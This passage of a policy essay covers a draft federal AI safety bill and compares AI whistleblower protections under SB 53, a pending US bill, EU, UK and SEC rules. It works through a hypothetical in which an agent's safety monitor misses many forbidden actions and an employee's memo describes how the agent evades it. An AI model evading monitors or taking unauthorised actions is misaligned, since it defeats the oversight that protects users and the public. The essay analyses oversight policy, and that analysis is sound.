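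Anthropic has sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts describes as early and private. Large developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and model reports, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. The government could block a model only if the department persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic. The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that its developer could no longer control. The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

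According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind the bill aims to guard against the most serious risks without stifling innovation. A reasonable argument for the bill is that one national rule would cover developers in all 50 states and spare them from writing similar reports for several regulators. Unlike the state laws, the draft would also have outside evaluators registered with the department regularly review each developer, and would require those evaluators to report certain imminent dangers to the department within 72 hours. Because the evaluators would send these reports themselves, the developer's lawyers and press officers could not soften them.

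But that duty covers only imminent risks of the kinds the bill lists, which might not include a monitor that misses 35% of forbidden actions. Anthropic can also present the bill as evidence that it welcomes regulation. It would deserve credit for that if the federal duties were stronger than the state duties they replaced. Readers can judge this only by comparing the final text with laws such as SB 315. The comparison matters because a modest federal law might weaken demand for stricter rules, as modest voluntary programmes did in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments.

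Congress could set a national rule and still leave stronger state rules in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would displace only weaker state laws, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, but Trahan may go ahead without him, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. Under such a federal minimum, Illinois could keep its published audits even if Congress also adopted Anthropic's evaluators.

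## Whistleblower protection in law

Auditors and evaluators see only part of what happens inside a developer, and often only staff know about a warning that managers ignored. A company loses control of the public account of a safety problem once those staff can safely correct it. Ruth could have sent her memo to a state official on the day the system card came out. Whether she dared would depend largely on what the company could do to her afterwards, which whistleblower law limits.

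When Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's lifelong non-disparagement agreement in 2024, he put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law offered him little protection. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report breaches of the law, but the signatories of the Right to Warn letter complained that many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, points out that workers in nuclear energy and aviation already have clearer protection.

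Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee, not for her objections. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that employees still at the company will notice this.

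### Five sets of rules

California's SB 53, which also contains the state's safety reporting duties, gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would be the first federal law written for AI workers. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have since written in support of the bill. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November 2026.

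The other three sets of rules cover many industries. The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state writes into its own law, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. Britain's rules are in the Employment Rights Act 1996. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and SEC rules protect people who report securities violations.

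The table's first column is based on AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and the second is based on the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The other columns summarise the legislation just named.

| | California SB 53 | US AI bill (pending) | EU directive | UK Act | US securities rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Covered employees; other employees if they report a breach of law | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants, and relatives or helpers at risk | Employees and many other workers, including agency staff | People who report to the SEC |
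| What they may report | Breaches of law; dangers from catastrophic risk | Breaches of federal law; security lapses; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU law | Breaches of law, dangers to health or safety, cover-ups | Possible securities violations |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief, including that the report is in the public interest | Reasonable belief |
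| Permitted recipients | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Employer or authorities; the public as a last resort | Employer, lawyer or listed regulators; others on stricter conditions | SEC |
| Anonymity | Internal channel at large developers | No provision | Each country decides; recipients must keep names confidential | No provision | Yes, through a lawyer if seeking a reward |
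| Duty to reply | Monthly updates through the internal channel | None | Acknowledgement in 7 days, feedback generally within 3 months | None | None |
| Burden of proof | Employer's, once the employee shows the report contributed | The same | Employer's, once the worker shows a report and harm | Employer must usually show why it acted | Mostly the employee's |
| Remedies | Court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Compensation without a cap; interim relief after dismissal | Reinstatement, double back pay |
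| Rewards | None | None | None | None | 10% to 30% of money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |

None of these laws requires the employee to be right, but SB 53 sets an unusually high bar for reporting a danger that breaks no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage from a single incident applies here too. According to LawAI's legal analysis, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count, whereas New York's existing law covers significant harm to one person. An AI-assisted cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count either, whatever its size. The child-safety concerns of the executive OpenAI fired would probably also fall outside this part of SB 53, unless they involved a breach of law.

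### A safety claim that the tests contradict

Suppose Ruth's company writes in its next system card that "our monitor reliably detects unauthorised actions". Ruth has repeated her 40 trials, and the monitor still misses 14. She doesn't know whether the claim is illegal, and it may not be.

In California, Ruth would do better to report the company's statement as misleading than to report the danger itself. Any employee may report a suspected breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI describes this as the first time employees have been able to correct a developer's statements about its safety framework, though only by reporting to the authorities. Ruth needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so she keeps her protection even if the attorney general later decides that the company made an honest mistake. The company's best reply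 would be that a monitor that misses some forbidden actions has little to do with catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Ruth tests safeguards, so she is probably a covered employee. LawAI thinks courts may have to decide whether the definition includes most staff whose work relates to safety or only the few who work on catastrophic risk. If Ruth is covered, she could report the danger itself, but she would have to connect the flaw to harm on that scale.

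If the attorney general sued the company, the public would learn about the contradiction. Otherwise, Ruth's report stays out of public records, and SB 53 doesn't expressly protect her if she tells a journalist. A hospital manager could therefore go on relying on a claim that an official knew was doubtful. The law lets employees correct a company's account for the state, but leaves the company largely in control of what everyone else reads.

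The federal bill sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete that phrase, warning that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. Ruth's company has already published a statement for its reputation that would also support this defence: "We reviewed it and are strengthening our safeguards."

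A whistleblower would probably not have to establish that the response was inadequate, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" is a violation. An unchanged miss rate would be a good reason to believe it. A colleague who knew about the flaw but had no access to the repair work would find it harder to show that his belief was reasonable.

The bill also covers breaches of federal but not state law, so Ruth couldn't rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements. That gap would narrow if Congress turned the state duties into federal ones, because breaching them would then count as a violation under Grassley's bill. The FRONTIER Act would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Representative Lori Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But if Congress replaced SB 53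 without passing Grassley's bill or keeping the state's employee protections, Ruth could lose most of her current protection.

In Britain, the law can protect a whistleblower who reports a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if it falls short of a catastrophe. Whistleblowers can qualify relatively easily if they tell their employer or a listed regulator. If they go to a journalist, they generally have to show that this was reasonable, that they weren't acting for personal gain, and that they had already tried the official routes or had good reason to fear them. An exceptionally serious failure makes it easier to qualify after going to a journalist.

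In the EU, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had breached the AI Act or another listed law. A misleading sentence on a website might not be a breach, but giving the European AI Office misleading information in reply to a formal request would be a stronger case. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials reply without learning the sender's name.

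Employees in America can also use the European regulator's reporting tool. Ganz and Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that some might prefer it if their own government lacks experts. However, California's SB 53 lists the attorney general and federal authorities as outside recipients, not a European regulator. An engineer in San Francisco who sent a memo to that regulator could therefore have no job protection under either Californian or European law.

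Securities law could help Ruth only if the safety claim mattered to investors. Legal 500 notes that the SEC has settled charges against two investment advisers for exaggerating their use of AI, though it might not treat an exaggerated safety claim the same way. If the company had used the false claim to sell the agent to a federal agency, she might also be able to sue on the government's behalf under the False Claims Act and receive a share of the money recovered.

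### A conversation with an outside assessor

Tomas is one of the two colleagues who warned managers about the monitor in the spring. Omar, the outside assessor, is working in the building, and Tomas tells him over lunch that the monitor has been faulty since March. The company fires Tomas for sharing confidential information.

SB 53 wouldn't protect the conversation, because Omar isn't the attorney general, a federal authority, Tomas's manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate. If Tomas had also emailed the same facts to his manager, the email would be protected, but the company could say it had fired him for the lunch conversation.

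The federal bill is less clear. It protects a report to "another individual working for the employer" who the worker reasonably believes can investigate the problem. If the company pays Omar, he arguably works for it. An assessor from METR, which takes no payment for its risk assessments, fits that description less well. Tomas may therefore have weaker protection when he reports to a more independent assessor, which the bill's sponsors presumably did not intend.

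Under British law, a worker who raises a concern with an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised is treated as having told the employer. Tomas would be in a much stronger position if the company's policy named Omar as someone staff could approach. The EU directive similarly lets a company appoint an outside party to run its internal channel. Without such an appointment, a private talk with an assessor does not count as an internal report, a report to an authority or a public disclosure. The SEC's rules protect communication with the SEC, so they wouldn't cover the lunch.

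A developer that wants its staff to talk to assessors could solve most of this problem fairly easily by naming the assessors in its policy and promising in writing not to punish anyone for answering their questions. OpenAI had given its staff no such rules when it dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators.

Omar has even less protection than Tomas. California's legislators removed protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore forbid an evaluator from taking a concern to the developer's board, a regulator or the public. The federal bill covers only the developer's own employees and contractors, so it leaves out Omar, who works for another organisation. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators are well placed to notice when a developer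 publishes only its better results or sets up a test so that it understates what a model can do.

They propose to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. Their main precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report shareholder fraud at public companies. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also covers contractors' employees. The usual remedies would still suit Omar poorly, because the developer can't fire him and he therefore has no lost wages to claim from it. But it can end his access or decline to invite his organisation back.

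### California's anonymous channel

SB 53 requires large developers to give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and breaches anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report.

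Read literally, this means the directors should see the whole memo, including the doubts about tests since March and the advice to delay. Ruth's manager removed that advice from the summary he sent up. The company could argue that a summary is enough, and the statute doesn't settle the point.

The channel would also create a dated record of what the directors knew. If the directors received Ruth's miss rate in March and the company published a misleading claim in April that its monitor was reliable, the company would find it much harder to defend that claim as reasonable and made in good faith.

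However, SB 53 doesn't require the company to finish its investigation, repair the monitor or delay the launch. The company could meet its duty to update Ruth by telling her every month, "We are still investigating and have taken no action." The law also doesn't define "reasonable". LawAI warns that a company could put the channel under its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report.

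Anonymity may also be easy to lose. If a company with 3,000 employees opens the channel only to its 60 covered employees, anyone looking for the author of a report has only 60 people to consider. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company to look for the author, which the chief executive of Barclays once did. The law also lets an employee use the channel if she believes her report in good faith, but protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone with a sincere suspicion but no data could therefore properly send a report, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

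A developer could easily present the channel as a credential by writing that "staff can raise safety concerns anonymously, receive monthly updates, and have their concerns reviewed by our board every quarter". That would be true even if the directors had read Ruth's memo and launched the agent anyway. Every large developer must do these things, so readers should learn almost nothing from hearing that one does. Readers need to know how many reports proved correct and what the company fixed, but SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish either. The attorney general's annual figures will cover employee reports that the attorney general has reviewed, not those that stay inside a company.

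An employee who knew that the channel was a sham could report a misleading boast about it to the attorney general if the boast concerned catastrophic risk. The channel is therefore most useful when staff also trust the outside route. AIWI, the nonprofit Koch founded, surveyed employees at leading AI companies, and every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually sceptical. They add that the attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

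### Contracts that forbid criticism

A law against retaliation does little for an employee who thinks she has signed away her right to speak. SB 53 forbids developers to adopt or enforce contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. Developers must also tell those employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or in writing once a year. Under the federal bill, no agreement could waive a worker's rights or force her into private arbitration before she sought relief. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, notes that SB 53 still permits arbitration agreements.

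Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act makes a contract term void to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. After leaving Google DeepMind, Andreas Kirsch published a lifetime non-disparagement clause that he said had no exception for protected disclosures. Under section 43J, the clause could not lawfully have stopped him from taking a qualifying concern to a British regulator. But a void clause can stay in the contract and may frighten anyone who doesn't know the law.

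The SEC's Rule 21F-17 deals with this better because it prohibits any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for requiring witnesses in internal investigations to sign a confidentiality statement, although the SEC knew of no employee who had stayed silent because of it. Gitau and colleagues want a similar rule in the federal AI bill.

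These rules protect only reports to particular recipients. SB 53 would not void a departing engineer's promise never to criticise her employer in public. It would have let Kokotajlo take a protected concern to the attorney general regardless of any agreement he had signed, but it would not have secured his right to warn the public.

### Proof, penalties and rewards

The burden of proof can decide a case when a company had two possible reasons to fire someone. Suppose Ruth reports the false claim and the company fires her for using her personal phone at work. She shows that her report contributed to the decision, but the judge thinks there is a 60% chance the company would have fired her over the phone anyway. That would be enough for the company in an ordinary civil case, where the more likely account wins. SB 53 requires the company to prove it with "clear and convincing" evidence, so it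 would probably lose.

She could also ask for a court order before the trial. The court must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other staff from using their rights, and its order stays in force during an appeal. The federal bill has no specific provision for early orders, and Gitau and colleagues recommend adding one. They also want the law to presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the company can show otherwise.

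SB 53's remedies are less certain. Luskin objects that the law doesn't explicitly provide for back pay or compensatory and punitive damages, while LawAI expects an employee who wins a case to be entitled to damages. The state can also fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation, which is less than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue. Gitau and colleagues suggest a maximum federal fine of 1% of worldwide revenue, which would be at least $5 million for a large developer.

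Double back pay under the federal bill may also fail to cover what senior staff lose. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and took a year to find another job would receive $600,000 plus interest. If she also lost $2 million in unvested equity, it is unclear whether she could recover it.

Rewards can make up for some of the risk of whistleblowing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care firms do a lot of business with the government, so their staff can often claim rewards under the False Claims Act. The difference is good evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, though health care fraud may also be easier for staff to recognise.

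The SEC's programme shows that rewards can attract many reports. In the year to September 2023, it received more than 18,000 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people. Most people who send a tip therefore receive nothing, and the agency needs enough staff to find the good tips.

Copying the SEC's formula into SB 53 would achieve little. The largest penalty for one violation is $1 million, so an award of 10% to 30% would be $100,000 to $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo put at risk. The SEC pays only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single violation of SB 53 wouldn't qualify. By contrast, 10% of a €600 million fine under the AI Act would be €60 million. A reward that large could encourage an employee to wait for a minor problem to become a serious breach, so lawmakers might do better to pay a fixed sum for a confirmed early warning.

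### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to object to employees publishing every worry. Ruth's full memo explains how to get an agent past its monitor, and a rival could learn a lot from an account of how the monitor works. SB 53 therefore requires officials to consider trade secrets and security carefully before they pass on an employee's report.

Employees also make mistakes. If one in 100 employees at a company of 3,000 misread a test each year and reported it to the state, officials would receive 30 mistaken reports a year. LawAI accepts that reports from people who work on safety incidents are likely to be better informed. But contractors often do the work of trying to make models misbehave, and SB 53 doesn't clearly cover them, so a limit meant to screen out uninformed reports can also exclude some of the best ones.

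Concerns about secrecy and error are a better reason to restrict who receives a report than to restrict its subject. An official who receives a mistaken memo in confidence can check it and put it aside, with little harm to the company. The same applies to a memo about a danger that might kill ten people, so the 50-person threshold does little for security. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure only when the other routes have failed or are futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. The EU directive takes a similar approach.

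Lawmakers could also protect a much narrower public statement. After Ruth reported the false claim to the attorney general, the law could let her say publicly that she had reported it and that internal tests contradicted a specific sentence in the system card, which she could identify. She wouldn't need to reveal how the agent evades the monitor. The company could reply, and if she was wrong, it could publish the test results to show it.
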